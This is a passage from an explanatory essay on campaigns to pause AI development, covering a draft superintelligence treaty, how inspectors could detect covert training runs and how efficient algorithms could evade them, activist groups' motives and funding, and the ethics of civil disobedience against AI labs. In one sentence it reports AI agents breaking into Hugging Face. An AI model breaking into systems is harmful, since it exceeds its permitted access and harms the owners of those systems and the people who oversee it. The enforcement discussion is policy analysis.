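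The example starts with both laboratories already paused, and getting there is a separate problem. Two companies can each sincerely promise to pause if the other does, then both keep racing because neither has paused. The LessWrong post *You Should Come to The AI Protest* suggests that each laboratory agree to stop "once every major AI lab commits to this policy". They would then all pause when the last one committed, so none would have to go first. Real agreements would also need more than two signatories, and Roussel and colleagues expect additional competitors to make restraint harder.

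### How inspectors could catch a cheat

Inspectors can count a company's chips more easily than they can find out what it intends. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of recent years, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. To reach PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ operations, which the House version of the Sanders bill also uses, a developer would need to run about 2,900 H100s for 100 days. That many chips need a sizeable building and several megawatts of electricity. Only a few companies can manufacture them, so a regulator could use sales records to find the chips and then check what they are being used for. PauseAI would add rewards for whistleblowers, monitoring of energy use, and inspections of chip factories.

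The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research nonprofit of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has turned this idea into a draft treaty. It published the full text in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of operations in a training run, track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

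MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) sets out fifteen treaty articles. Article I bars signatories from developing superintelligence or letting anyone under their jurisdiction work towards it. MIRI modelled it on the first article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Signatories would not have to enforce the ban on countries outside the treaty, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. The wording does not specify how far they could go against a country that refuses to join.

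Enforcement is weakest against more efficient algorithms. If new methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, the project that takes 2,900 chips today would take about 90 in five years, which inspectors could easily miss. PauseAI warns that training a potential superintelligence may eventually cost a few thousand dollars, so it suggests that governments consider restricting publication of more efficient algorithms and limiting hardware improvements. But a new algorithm can fit in a short file, and banning its publication would restrict academic freedom far more than limiting giant data centres would. Governments could also lower the limit on operations every year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in a conference version of the MIRI draft, think the agreement would be technically sufficient today but that advances in AI could weaken it. They also concede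 that it does not yet have the political support it needs.

Legal data centres would also be hard to monitor. If existing AI systems stay in use, many thousands of chips will keep running them, and inspectors would have to make sure that none of those chips are secretly training a new model. Tom's Hardware doubts that treaties can work because training is "physically invisible". That is an exaggeration, because the buildings are easy to see, but outsiders can't see what the chips inside are computing. Companies and armies would have to let foreign inspectors examine computations they consider secret.

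Counting chips would do even less to enforce the ban on recursive self-improvement. A developer breaks that ban by having a model do AI research, whatever the size of the training run. Inspectors would need records of what the company's models had been doing, and would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming.

### What if China carries on?

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that an American moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". According to Roussel and colleagues, who quote him, his main evidence is that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

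This is a strong argument against the United States stopping alone, and most of the groups accept it. PauseAI wrote that nobody can expect countries or companies to give up a competitive advantage for long if others do not. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts want a deal like those on nuclear weapons, in which both sides accept limits and inspections.

Ban RSI is more willing to go first. It says that somebody has to take "moral leadership" and that China can easily steal American advances anyway, citing a small startup that it says needed only 12 hours to hack into Anthropic's internal messages. If that is right, racing doesn't give the United States a secure lead. But a company could respond to the risk of theft by improving its security, and that risk doesn't show what Chinese laboratories can develop themselves.

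Whether China would keep to a joint halt depends partly on how far behind it is. Roussel and colleagues use a game-theoretic model in which two states, which may be unequal, each choose to race or pause. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both made the same choice, and the winner takes everything. By their formulas, if losing control would be between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader does best to pause and the other state does best to race. The state that is behind has little to lose and could catch up by racing. If the loser could still expect 30 per cent of the benefits, that state would agree to pause once losing control was more than about 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. A treaty is therefore more likely to hold if it promises China a share of the eventual benefits of safe AI.

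The model supports some demands better than others. In the model, a state that "pauses" moves more slowly and makes its system safe, and if both states pause, one of them still eventually wins. This resembles a temporary halt that ends with a safe system. The model provides no support for Stop AI's permanent ban, under which nobody ever wins.

The alternative to a treaty is for American companies to get far enough ahead to be careful later. Aaron Scher of MIRI argued in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that this would leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems. People who expect those problems to be easy may think that is enough time.

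Critics also fear that a halt would move the work to less careful developers. If one cautious company stops, its researchers and customers can go to a rival. The conditional pause largely avoids this because all the major laboratories would stop together, but a smaller company outside the agreement could still hire the idle researchers. Chip tracking would limit what such a company could build, at least in countries that had signed a treaty. The objection is strongest against Ban RSI's request that Anthropic act first. In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that using each Claude model to help build the next is one of its most significant advantages, so if it stopped, a rival that kept using its own models this way might overtake it.

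### Stored-up hardware and postponed cures

A halt on training would not by itself stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better methods. If the stock of chips doubled every year, the first training run after a four-year halt could be 16 times as large as the last one before it. Progress might then come as a sudden jump, which is more dangerous than small steps because people have less chance to notice and correct problems.

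Advocates can reply that governments able to enforce a halt could also end it by gradually raising the limit on training. But this would not stop a country that withdrew or cheated on a large scale from using all its stored-up hardware at once. Limiting hardware progress, as PauseAI suggests, would reduce that danger, but it would extend the pause from a handful of AI companies to much of the computer industry.

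A stronger objection is that a pause could delay treatments that more capable AI might help find for diseases that are killing people now. The groups answer that most useful AI would be exempt. PauseAI would not restrict systems that recognise cancer in images, and Stop the AI Race wants researchers to build more of these narrow tools. Sloan cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who often says that businesses and researchers would need decades to absorb the AI that already exists. But some cures may need better general systems than today's, and people would die without those cures.

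If a ten-year halt delayed treatments that would save a million people a year, ten million people would die as a result. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive now, the halt would still save more lives than were lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. Most activists think the reduction would be far larger. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million, or who thinks a halt would merely postpone it, should conclude that the delay does more harm than good.

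### When would a halt end?

Critics of the word "temporary" point out that a pause that may last forever is hard to tell apart from a ban. PauseAI's pause would end once people know how to build powerful AI safely, but its proposal does not specify which test would prove that. In its 2025 text, MIRI expects its agreement to postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades".

Advocates have a good reason not to set an end date for a pause, since it might arrive before anyone had solved the problem. Medicines regulators don't promise to approve a drug by a certain year either. But a drug company knows which trials it has to run, and none of the six groups has told AI developers what the equivalent would be. Without a test, officials at an international agency would have to decide when to lift the pause. They would be blamed for a catastrophe they had allowed, but probably not for a cure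 that nobody had discovered, so they would have a strong incentive to keep the pause in place.

Irreplaceable's freeze has a clearer end, because it would be easy to tell when the rules had passed. But legislators could pass them even if no one had learned how to control a more capable system.

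## Who joins, who pays, and why the groups stay small

Any of these halts would require governments to overrule some of the world's richest companies. The groups that want one can rely on only a few hundred people, and several are short of money. Polls suggest, however, that far more people agree with them.

### Who the activists are

Nobody appears to have published a survey or ethnography of AI safety protesters. Struckman and Kupiec interviewed people who had signed the 2023 letter, but signing a letter takes much less commitment than joining a group. Most information about members comes from activists' own posts and from the people reporters quote, who tend to be organisers or have unusual stories. Members whose ages are known range from 22 to 71.

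Many of PauseAI's leaders have technical backgrounds. Joseph Miller was a software engineer and has worked on technical AI safety for more than four years. Maxime Fournes, who has run PauseAI Global since December 2025, writes that he spent about ten years in deep learning and then two years as a full-time, unpaid organiser (da Rui and Fournes, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*). PauseAI's FAQ, as quoted in a reader comment on Transformer's guide to the protest groups, describes most members as "techno-optimists" and says many work in AI development, but gives no figures.

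Guido Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI had protested for other causes before they turned to AI, and Irreplaceable's founders already knew how to organise a national protest.

PauseAI's volunteers more often start with no campaigning experience. PauseAI Australia has seven regular volunteers who taught themselves to campaign and together work about 40 hours a week. One of the chapter's founding directors is a maths teacher who learned about the dangers of AI mainly from posts on the forum LessWrong. Another volunteer, who works in IT automation, spent about six hours writing their first email to a politician.

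That makes it harder for PauseAI to grow. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a risky civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause. The main difference was that those who went were more likely than those who withdrew to have organised before and to have friends who were also going. Many PauseAI recruits have never organised before, and people who discovered the subject by reading on their own may not know any other members.

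### Extinction, jobs, anger and company

Fear of extinction seems to have motivated most of the organisers, but newer members have more varied motives. In the discussion under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, the maths teacher estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other risks and grievances. PauseAI Australia still tries to focus its message to politicians on extinction, which means that many of its members are supporting a campaign about something other than their main concern.

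PauseAI also uses worries about jobs to recruit people. In mid-2026 its chapters were running a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which starts with employment and moves on to the risk of catastrophe. The French chapter held demonstrations in three cities at once, found six partner organisations and collected more than 70 testimonies.

Anger at the companies is a separate motive. Irreplaceable accuses "a handful of rich and powerful tech executives" of trying to write the future of civilisation, and it mentions jobs, children and electricity bills well before existential risk. KQED reported that a sign at Irreplaceable's San Francisco rally read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech". People with this motive might be satisfied if the public owned the companies or shared in their profits, even if the companies kept training larger models.

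Some members also want company. Believing that everyone may soon die is lonely, especially if your friends find the idea ridiculous. Da Rui and Fournes describe local groups as places where caring about AI risk is normal, and they think this attracts people and keeps them. Miller credits social events, such as a party for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with keeping members active for months and years. Friendship can hold a group together through long periods without success, but people who mostly talk to fellow believers may forget how their message sounds to everyone else.

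One person can have all these motives. Benjamin Rosman, who signed the 2023 letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that "you weigh it up". People probably decide whether to join a march in much the same way.

### Where the money comes from

By June 2026 PauseAI had operated for three years on less than $600,000, not counting PauseAI US. That is about $200,000 a year across more than 15 countries, or roughly $13,000 per country. Goldman names the Future of Life Institute as PauseAI's largest single funder.

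Small payments make a big difference to a volunteer organisation like PauseAI. It appealed for €21,000 to pay at least ten volunteers €175 a month each throughout 2026. It said this would let someone who could otherwise spare only a few hours at weekends lead a chapter. PauseAI also reports that volunteers' projects have received more than €40,000 in small grants, and that Google, one of the companies whose work it wants to halt, gives it free advertising worth $10,000 a month.

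PauseAI Global's new professional team costs more than the volunteer network did. Da Rui and Fournes said the group needed at least $300,000 a year to survive, 50% more than its previous average, and expected the money to run out in October 2026. With $1 million a year, they would hire two regional organisers and start chapters in Asia. With $3.5 million, they would have five regional organisers and run their first paid publicity campaigns. PauseAI chapters were still marching in November, but it is unclear whether PauseAI Global could still pay its staff.

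PauseAI Global covered all of PauseAI UK's costs, about £100,000 a year, but could do so only until the end of June 2026. By early July the British group had raised about £13,000 from individuals in two months. That would last about seven weeks at its usual rate of spending, or around three months at the minimum rate, by PauseAI UK's estimate. It held marches in September and November, so either more donors came forward or the staff worked for little or nothing.

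Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was able to leave her previous job because individuals gave her about $400 to $10,000 each, according to the organization. She also won a grant. For 2024–25, PauseAI US planned to spend roughly $300,000 a year, including $260,000 on salaries. Its local groups rely on unpaid leaders, whom it asks for 5 to 10 hours a week.

ControlAI began as an offshoot of Conjecture, Connor Leahy's AI startup, and had enough money to fly a blimp over the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. It is unclear who funds its work now, or who funds Stop the AI Race and Stop AI. A blockade, though, requires little more than a chain, a padlock and people willing to face arrest.

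| Group | Yearly budget | Main donors | Paid staff | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | About $200,000 on average, 2023–26; $300,000 needed from 2026 | Future of Life Institute is the largest | Small executive team and several country organisers | Dutch foundation with charity tax status |
| PauseAI UK | About £100,000 | PauseAI Global until June 2026, then individuals | At least the director | Separate entity, not a registered charity |
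| PauseAI US | About $300,000 (2024–25) | Future of Life Institute, individuals | Number unclear | US charity, according to a prospective donor |
| PauseAI France | Unclear | More than 100 paying members | Some | Unclear |
| PauseAI Australia | Self-funded | No grants | None known | Nonprofit |
| ControlAI | Unclear | Unclear | 9 to 15 during its British campaign | Nonprofit |
| Stop AI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
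| Stop the AI Race | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Irreplaceable | Unclear | Undisclosed; also takes small donations online | Organisers at $2,000 a week | Nonprofit with an Education Fund and an Action Fund |
| Encode | Unclear | Individuals and foundations, including the Future of Life Institute | About 10 | Nonprofit |

### Are the groups a front for wealthy donors?

Some critics say rich sponsors created these campaigns and disguised them as spontaneous public anger, a practice known as astroturfing. OpenAI raised a similar suspicion about Encode when it sent its subpoenas.

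The groups' known funding is too small to have paid for a mass movement. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strong AI safety rules, according to Common Dreams' *Stand With the People*. That is more than 40 times what PauseAI had available to spend over three years. Donors who worry about AI also give far more to research. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists one grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the main funder of AI safety work, to an institute that studies trends in AI.

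But even a small sum gives a donor power if the group has little other money. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $200,000, about two-thirds of what the American group planned to spend in a year. The institute's wealth comes largely from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a very rich co-founder of Ethereum, gave it in 2021. Da Rui and Fournes want to hire a fundraiser so that PauseAI is "never again one grant away from closing". If losing one donor would close a group, its staff may avoid doing things that would annoy him, even if he never gives them an order.

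The institute probably did not dictate PauseAI's main demand. Joep Meindertsma took the idea of a pause from the institute's open letter when he founded the group, and he started with volunteers on a chat server, before it could hire anyone. The institute probably chose a group that already agreed with it, which makes any influence hard to detect. A decision by PauseAI that the institute disliked would be a better test. In any case, a funder cannot order unpaid volunteers to give up their time.

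PauseAI UK has made itself harder to check. In July 2026, it explained that much of the money on offer came from donors who wanted to stay anonymous to the public. Miller, who wrote the explanation, said this would raise suspicions, for example that a donor has shares in one AI company and wants protests against its competitors, or is betting that AI shares will fall. He also gave innocent reasons for anonymity, saying that some donors work at AI companies and fear retaliation, and that some also want to fund think tanks that avoid any link with protesters.

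The group says it will know who its donors are even if the public does not. Anyone giving more than £10,000 has to explain where the money came from and declare major financial interests in AI. The board must approve donations, and the group will return a gift if a donor with such an interest tries to steer its strategy. These rules are sensible, but the board consists of Miller, Meindertsma and two other long-standing members, so outsiders have to trust them to apply the rules. Miller would rather publish everything. He finds it "a bit embarrassing" that supporters of something he considers common sense won't put their names to it.

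Secrecy about funding is common in AI politics, including on the side that favours regulation. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action, which is aligned with Anthropic, passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to election funds. Although Public First Action is not a protest group, its secrecy makes it easier to suspect the protest groups too.

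The accusation is best supported in the case of Irreplaceable. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that the group names no donors and was offering organisers $2,000 a week, or about $104,000 a year, to coordinate about a dozen college campuses each. Jeremy Ornstein, who led its rally outside OpenAI, also works for the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of an AI safety fellowship has said that Irreplaceable originated there. Protos, a cryptocurrency news site, is openly hostile and brings up the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, who had nothing to do with Irreplaceable, but the group should still respond to the article's facts about staff and pay.

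Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, including National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the Women's March. These three existed long before this campaign and have their own reasons to worry about AI. Paying organisers doesn't make a protest fake, as unions do it all the time. But Irreplaceable wants ordinary people to take power back from rich executives, so it should be able to tell them who is paying for the campaign.

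### Millions agree and hundreds march

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64 per cent of respondents wanted superintelligence delayed. If they were representative, about 170 million American adults hold that view. Support may have grown since, because AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, after the poll. Yet Americans have sent only about 195,000 messages to their representatives with ControlAI's help, about one for every 900 people who agree, and the most recent march in San Francisco drew about 150 people.

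The polls may exaggerate support. Groups with a stake in the answer paid for several of them, including the institute's poll and the British one that ControlAI ran with YouGov. The AI Policy Institute, which also polls people on AI, received about $2.3 million in a year, most of it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on AI risk. Reputable pollsters can produce honest results for a sponsor, but the sponsor usually chooses the questions. Fewer people might favour waiting if the question mentioned China or delays to medical treatments.

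Even if the true figure were half as high, the gap between opinion and turnout would be very large. The AI Policy Institute planned to spend $3.87 million on its core work in 2026, more than six times what PauseAI spent in three years, so the field has put more money into studying public opinion than into organising people.

### Why so few take part

The gap is partly due to low salience, meaning that people agree with a cause but give it little weight when they vote or act. When the Australian IT worker first met a politician's staffer, the staffer said that no constituent had ever raised AI, although surveys at the time had found that four-fifths of people were concerned about its negative effects. The IT worker concluded that concern does not lead people to contact anyone. Politicians notice when people don't speak up. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI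 in February 2026 that she agreed with it but needed to see more public support. Low salience is not the whole explanation, though. The alarming news of September 2026 brought PauseAI UK tens of thousands of sign-ups, but very few of those people marched in November.

Free-riding also keeps the groups small, because a pause would protect people who stay at home as much as people who march. As an invented example, suppose one extra marcher raises the chance of a pause by one in a billion, and a pause would cut everyone's risk of dying by ten percentage points. Marching then lowers the marcher's own risk by one in ten billion, too little to justify the trip. Across eight billion people, however, it saves 0.8 lives on average, which is a lot for one afternoon. The example shows why the cause appeals to effective altruists, who count everyone's life, and why self-interest alone draws few people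 to protests.

Da Rui and Fournes expect faster growth once people see that their own interests are at stake. That may happen, since frightened people rarely calculate whether they could leave protesting to others. But free-riding can't explain why this movement is smaller than others. Climate protesters also seek benefits that people who stay home would share, and they have drawn far larger crowds.

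Superintelligence is also hard to organize against because it has no victims yet and no obvious protest site except an office building. A wronged person helps a campaign, and Waging Nonviolence (2025), in an article by the research group Social Change Lab, describes how activists rallied around Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The article credits his case with forcing San Francisco to ban the technology, but the city did so in 2019, the year before his arrest. The article also acknowledges that protests over such cases have stayed local and have not joined into a larger movement.

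Data centres give people a place to protest. A planned data centre has an address and would use local water and electricity, and a local authority can sometimes refuse permission. Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026) describes opponents of data centres as the loudest voices against AI so far. Politicians have followed them, including Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders, who proposed a moratorium on new data centres in March 2026. Weigel's *The Green New Deal fades as climate activism evolves* (2026) describes the proposal as one outlet for the energy that used to go into the Green New Deal, a climate and jobs plan.

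Some of the people at the data-centre protests might otherwise have marched against superintelligence, but probably not many. People who go to a planning meeting because they are worried about their water supply would usually not have campaigned for an AI treaty with China instead. Data-centre groups could also be useful allies, since developers need data centres to train larger models. PauseAI has kept its distance from general anti-AI feeling because it fears violence and a reputation for opposing technology. This protects its message but loses it many possible recruits.

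Many people also find talk of extinction hard to believe. Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer. But talk of extinction is probably not the main obstacle, because campaigns that lead with other harms haven't drawn much bigger crowds so far. Pull the Plug brought about as many people to the London march in February as PauseAI did, and Irreplaceable's San Francisco rally was tiny.

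Embarrassment may keep more people away than disbelief does. Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares worried citizens to fund managers, who keep their clients if they lose money when everyone else does but are sacked if they lose it alone. People who suspect that AI could kill everyone may likewise say nothing until enough others have said it first. This would explain why many more people send a private message than march, although sending a message is also much less work. It would also keep small marches small, because a thin crowd makes the belief look eccentric.

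PauseAI's preferred explanation is a shortage of organisers. About 200 people apply to volunteer every month, and da Rui and Fournes say that newcomers arrive faster than the federation can absorb them. If one applicant in ten stayed active, PauseAI would gain about 240 volunteers a year, more than twice the number who reliably turn up for its British chapter. Da Rui and Fournes were asking for money when they wrote this, so they had a reason to blame a lack of it. But the events of September support their explanation. A group with tens of thousands of new contacts needs people to phone them, invite them to a meeting and introduce them to someone they will want to see again.

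The French chapter provides some further evidence. It employs its own staff and started ten local groups in roughly the first half of 2026. However, its committed members may have come first and made it possible to pay staff.

Fournes is more than 80 per cent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. Irreplaceable's walkout is a reason to doubt him, because it had paid organisers, a popular message and well-known partners. But Irreplaceable launched less than eight weeks before the walkout, which left very little time for strangers to become friends.

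## Is it right to break the law to stop AI development?

Philosophers have argued for decades about when citizens of a democracy may break the law for a cause, but they mostly had segregation, war, nuclear weapons or the climate in mind. Very little of their work deals with protests against AI, so applying it to them takes some interpretation.

This example is loosely based on Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI. Five people sit down in front of the main door of an AI laboratory on a weekday morning. They hurt nobody, give their names, and tell anyone who asks that the company's work could kill everyone. Employees can still leave by another exit. After four hours the police carry the protesters away.

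### Four accounts of justified lawbreaking

*John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), treats civil disobedience as a kind of public speech. Protesters openly and nonviolently break a law to tell the majority that it is violating principles of justice it already accepts. They show their sincerity by accepting the legal consequences, though they may contest the charge in court. They may break a law they don't object to, such as the one against trespass. The sit-in fits this description if the five are using the doorway to be heard. If they aim to stop the company's work, Rawls would call it obstruction, which he treats separately.

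Rawls sets three conditions for justified civil disobedience in a nearly just democracy. The protesters must be opposing a substantial and clear injustice, normal political appeals must have failed, and groups with equally good claims must limit their combined lawbreaking so that it does not damage the constitution. AI protesters easily meet the last condition, because very few people break the law over AI. Whether they meet the second is debatable. Rawls requires only that protesters have found the majority immovable or apathetic, not that they have exhausted every legal means. But when Wynd Kaufmyn and her colleagues chained OpenAI's door in February 2025, the movement was less than two years old, and California's legislature had recently passed a safety bill that the governor vetoed.

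The sit-in does worst on the requirement of clear injustice, by which Rawls means wrongs that anyone can see, such as denying a minority the vote. He would leave disputes that depend on "theoretical and speculative beliefs" to ordinary politics, and the dispute over the danger from a future AI system is of that kind. The protesters can reply that exposing people to a risk of death without their consent violates a basic right. That is a good reply if the risk is real, but they would first have to persuade the majority that it is.

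Martin Luther King Jr. was more willing to apply pressure. *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (King, 1963) describes four steps of a nonviolent campaign: establishing the facts, negotiating, "self-purification" and direct action. Direct action should create enough tension to force people who have refused to negotiate to do so. In Birmingham, the campaigners chose the Easter shopping season so that merchants would lose sales. For self-purification, they held workshops in which volunteers asked themselves whether they could take blows without hitting back. Stop AI's split in November 2025, when a founder allegedly punched a colleague, suggests why such preparation matters.

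The sit-in has much less bargaining power than King's campaign did. Birmingham's merchants could take down humiliating signs and get their customers back. A laboratory loses little if its staff work from home for a morning, and it has almost nothing to negotiate with Stop AI, which demands that it close for good.

King also argued that a law is unjust if a majority inflicts it on people who have no vote. Californian activists can vote, but a catastrophe would also kill children and foreigners, who can't vote on American law. Trespass law itself is not unjust. King thought that a fair law, such as one requiring parade permits, becomes unjust when officials use it to maintain segregation, but police who clear a private doorway are not misusing the law that way.

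Kimberley Brownlee, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, starts from the protester's conscience. She wrote *Expert Report* (Brownlee 2023) for a Canadian court trying two climate activists. In it, she requires that a protest have a just cause, be a last resort and cause no more disruption than necessary (parsimony). The sit-in does well on parsimony because it is short and harms nobody. Whether its cause is just is as disputed here as it is under Rawls's conditions.

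But Brownlee also defends a right to object out of sincerely held conviction, even when the objector is wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, she and the philosopher Candice Delmas describe her proposal to let courts excuse people who had deep and sincere reasons to believe they were justified. A judge could then be lenient with the five protesters without deciding whether AI is dangerous. Judges would have to be just as lenient with people who block the door of an abortion clinic out of sincere conviction.

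Delmas goes further, arguing that the usual reasons for obeying the law, such as fairness and the duty to help people in danger, can also oblige people to resist injustice. Some of that resistance may be "uncivil", meaning covert, evasive, offensive or violent. *Uncivil Disobedience* opens with the suffragettes, who smashed shop windows and cut telegraph wires. The sit-in is civil, so it doesn't need this broader justification. If AI does threaten everyone, people who know this may have a duty to act, but they can fulfil it without blocking a door. Connor Leahy of ControlAI told Democracy Now! that the best thing citizens can do is contact their lawmakers, which disrupts other people much less.

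### A disputed danger and a lawful business

Protest against nuclear weapons is probably the closest precedent, because protesters feared a catastrophe that had not happened and experts disagreed about how to prevent it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ronald Dworkin thought such protest unjustifiable to the extent that it depended on judgements about policy instead of basic principles. Robert Goodin replied that the line between policy and justice is arbitrary. Goodin's reply is convincing for AI, since a policy that might kill everyone is also a matter of justice, but it doesn't show who is right about the danger.

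Effective altruists have had a similar argument. In *Why aren’t we engaging in direct action (including civil disobedience)*, a discussion on one of their forums, a participant objected that experts widely agree about the harm from carbon dioxide but not about extinction from AI. The discussion also includes the reply that one can support a moratorium without expecting extinction, and it cites a 2021 survey of 44 AI risk researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 32.5 per cent. People who choose to study AI risk probably rate it higher than other experts do, so the survey is poor evidence of a consensus. Activists could instead argue that disagreement is a reason for caution when a mistake would be irreversible, though this argument supports a safety law more directly than it supports a blockade.

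The legality of the laboratory's work matters less, because philosophers have accepted banks, factory farms and private laboratories as targets of civil disobedience. The activists are also complaining that a law is missing, so they can't protest by breaking the law they object to. The law against trespass is one of the few they can break to make their point.

The sit-in will almost certainly not prevent a catastrophe, but it could be justified in other ways. *Civil Disobedience* (Suber, 1999) lists purposes for breaking the law, including publicising a cause, appealing to the public's conscience and forcing negotiations. But if the purpose is publicity, the protesters need a reason to think that blocking the door will get their message across better than standing beside it.

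### Are the protesters blackmailing the company?

Employees could reach their desks by dragging aside the protesters blocking their way, but most would think it wrong to risk injuring them. In *Sit-ins, Blockades, and Lock-ons*, Lai (2024) asks whether such protests are moral blackmail, which means leaving someone to choose between doing what you want and doing something wrong. In one of Lai's examples, a man leaves his dog on the doorstep of someone who has refused to look after it, knowing this person won't let it die.

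Lai argues that whether it is right to break the law depends on what the target should have been doing anyway. If a coal company already has a duty to stop exporting coal, activists who lock themselves to its railway merely give it another reason to stop. But people who chain themselves together inside a clinic that is entitled to provide abortions are blackmailing the staff. Lai also requires protesters to put only themselves at risk and keep the disruption in proportion to the goal.

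The five protesters pass the tests of self-risk and proportion, but whether they are blackmailing the company depends on whether it ought to stop, which is the question in dispute. Receptionists and cleaners cannot halt the research, so they have a stronger complaint than the executives. Their position is much like that of the drivers in another of Lai's examples, whom climate protesters delay on a road. Lai suggests that such drivers may have a duty to listen to a good-faith protest and then act politically.

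That duty may not arise if the protesters have been careless about their beliefs. Kaufmyn took some care when she cited Sam Altman's own warning as a reason for the blockade. But she also told Democracy Now! from jail that technology executives care only about being uploaded to computers and made immortal, which she can't know about all of them.

### The case for the sit-in and the case against

Supporters can argue that the public has not consented to the risks of AI. The owners of a chemical plant with a 1 per cent chance of destroying a town could not justify running it on the grounds that no law forbade it, and AI companies may be taking a similar risk with everyone in the world. Telling activists to use legal channels also assumes that those channels are fair. Brownlee argues that rich people who benefit from the status quo can usually make themselves heard best, and that disobedience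 can partly correct this. The same imbalance exists in AI policy. By lgonza's count, British ministers met companies and other supporters of AI hundreds of times, but met ControlAI about once.

Supporters can also borrow King's answer to people who told him to wait, which was that "wait" had almost always meant "never". Delay could be even worse with AI, because a company might build a system nobody can control while legislators are still debating.

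The main argument against the sit-in is that each protester acts on a private forecast. Suppose another group believes just as sincerely that advanced AI will cure cancer and that a pause would lead to millions of deaths. By the same reasoning, its members could block an AI regulator's offices. Both groups would have shown conviction, but nobody would be any closer to knowing which was right. Rawls accepts that citizens must decide for themselves when to disobey, but he expects them to appeal to principles that others share, and a forecast is not a shared principle.

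Democracies leave such disagreements to elected politicians, who have considered AI safety and have so far chosen weaker rules than the activists want. The philosopher David Lefkowitz, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, replies that a minority might have won with more time or money. He therefore thinks the right to take part in politics includes a right to keep arguing through limited disobedience. This reasoning supports a sit-in of a few hours much better than an attempt to close the company by force.

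Critics also worry that lawbreaking will turn the public against the cause or lead to violence. King compared blaming his peaceful protests for violence to blaming a robbed man for having money. His comparison is a good answer when opponents attack the protesters, but it doesn't help if the protesters' own side may become violent, as Stop AI feared when its founder Sam Kirchner disappeared.

### Why enormous stakes seem to permit too much

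*The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI to a meteor with a 10 per cent chance of destroying all life. It argues that governments would surely cooperate to stop the meteor, but that petitions may not be enough to make them cooperate on AI. The comparison slightly favours the activists, because astronomers could measure a meteor's path and the risk from AI can't be measured that way. A larger problem is that the same reasoning could justify much more extreme actions than a sit-in.

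About eight billion people are alive today, so an act that reduces the chance of extinction by *p* saves 8 billion × *p* lives on average. An act that killed one person would do more good than harm whenever *p* was greater than one in eight billion. Nobody can rule out an effect that small, so the calculation seems to justify almost any crime.

Some philosophers defend more than sit-ins. In *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, Arridge (2023) argues that destroying property for environmental ends can be justified, other things being equal, as a defence of other people. David Krueger urged only nonviolent action when he compared AI companies to a gunman, according to Gazetteer SF. But people may use force against a real gunman, so the comparison also supports more than he intended.

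One reply is that enormous stakes also make mistakes more harmful. Suppose an attack has one chance in a million of securing a treaty that prevents extinction and two chances in a million of wrecking a treaty that would have prevented it. On average, the attack would cause 8,000 more deaths than it prevents, besides those of its victims. Nobody knows the real probabilities, or even which is larger, so the calculation can't justify the attack. It can't justify the sit-in either, but a sit-in doesn't need it, because it does little damage if the protesters are wrong, and a free society can tolerate a few hours' inconvenience for the sake of open argument.

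Defenders of nonviolence also hold that people have rights that good results cannot override. Lai's example is activists who kidnap strangers and tie them to a railway to stop coal trains. This is wrong even if the trains should stop, because people may risk their own bodies for a cause but not anyone else's. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences won't accept this limit, so their case against violence would have to rely on the reply about mistakes.

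An appeal to self-defence fails for a more practical reason, which is that defensive force must have some prospect of stopping the threat. Injuring an executive would not stop his company, let alone its rivals. Sitting in a doorway for four hours would not stop them either, which is why the sit-in is easier to defend as speech. Defending it as speech also rules out violence, since, as Rawls argues, violence is incompatible with addressing people's sense of justice. Activists who say they are acting in self-defence need a different reason to rule it out.

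Gandhi and King had political reasons for nonviolence as well as moral ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the political theorist Karuna Mantena, who argues that both men thought violence was futile and likely to produce a worse political order. Their reasoning suits the campaign to stop AI development, because a treaty on AI would need the lasting cooperation of governments and engineers, and attacks would make that cooperation harder to get.

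### Is a hunger strike persuasion or coercion?

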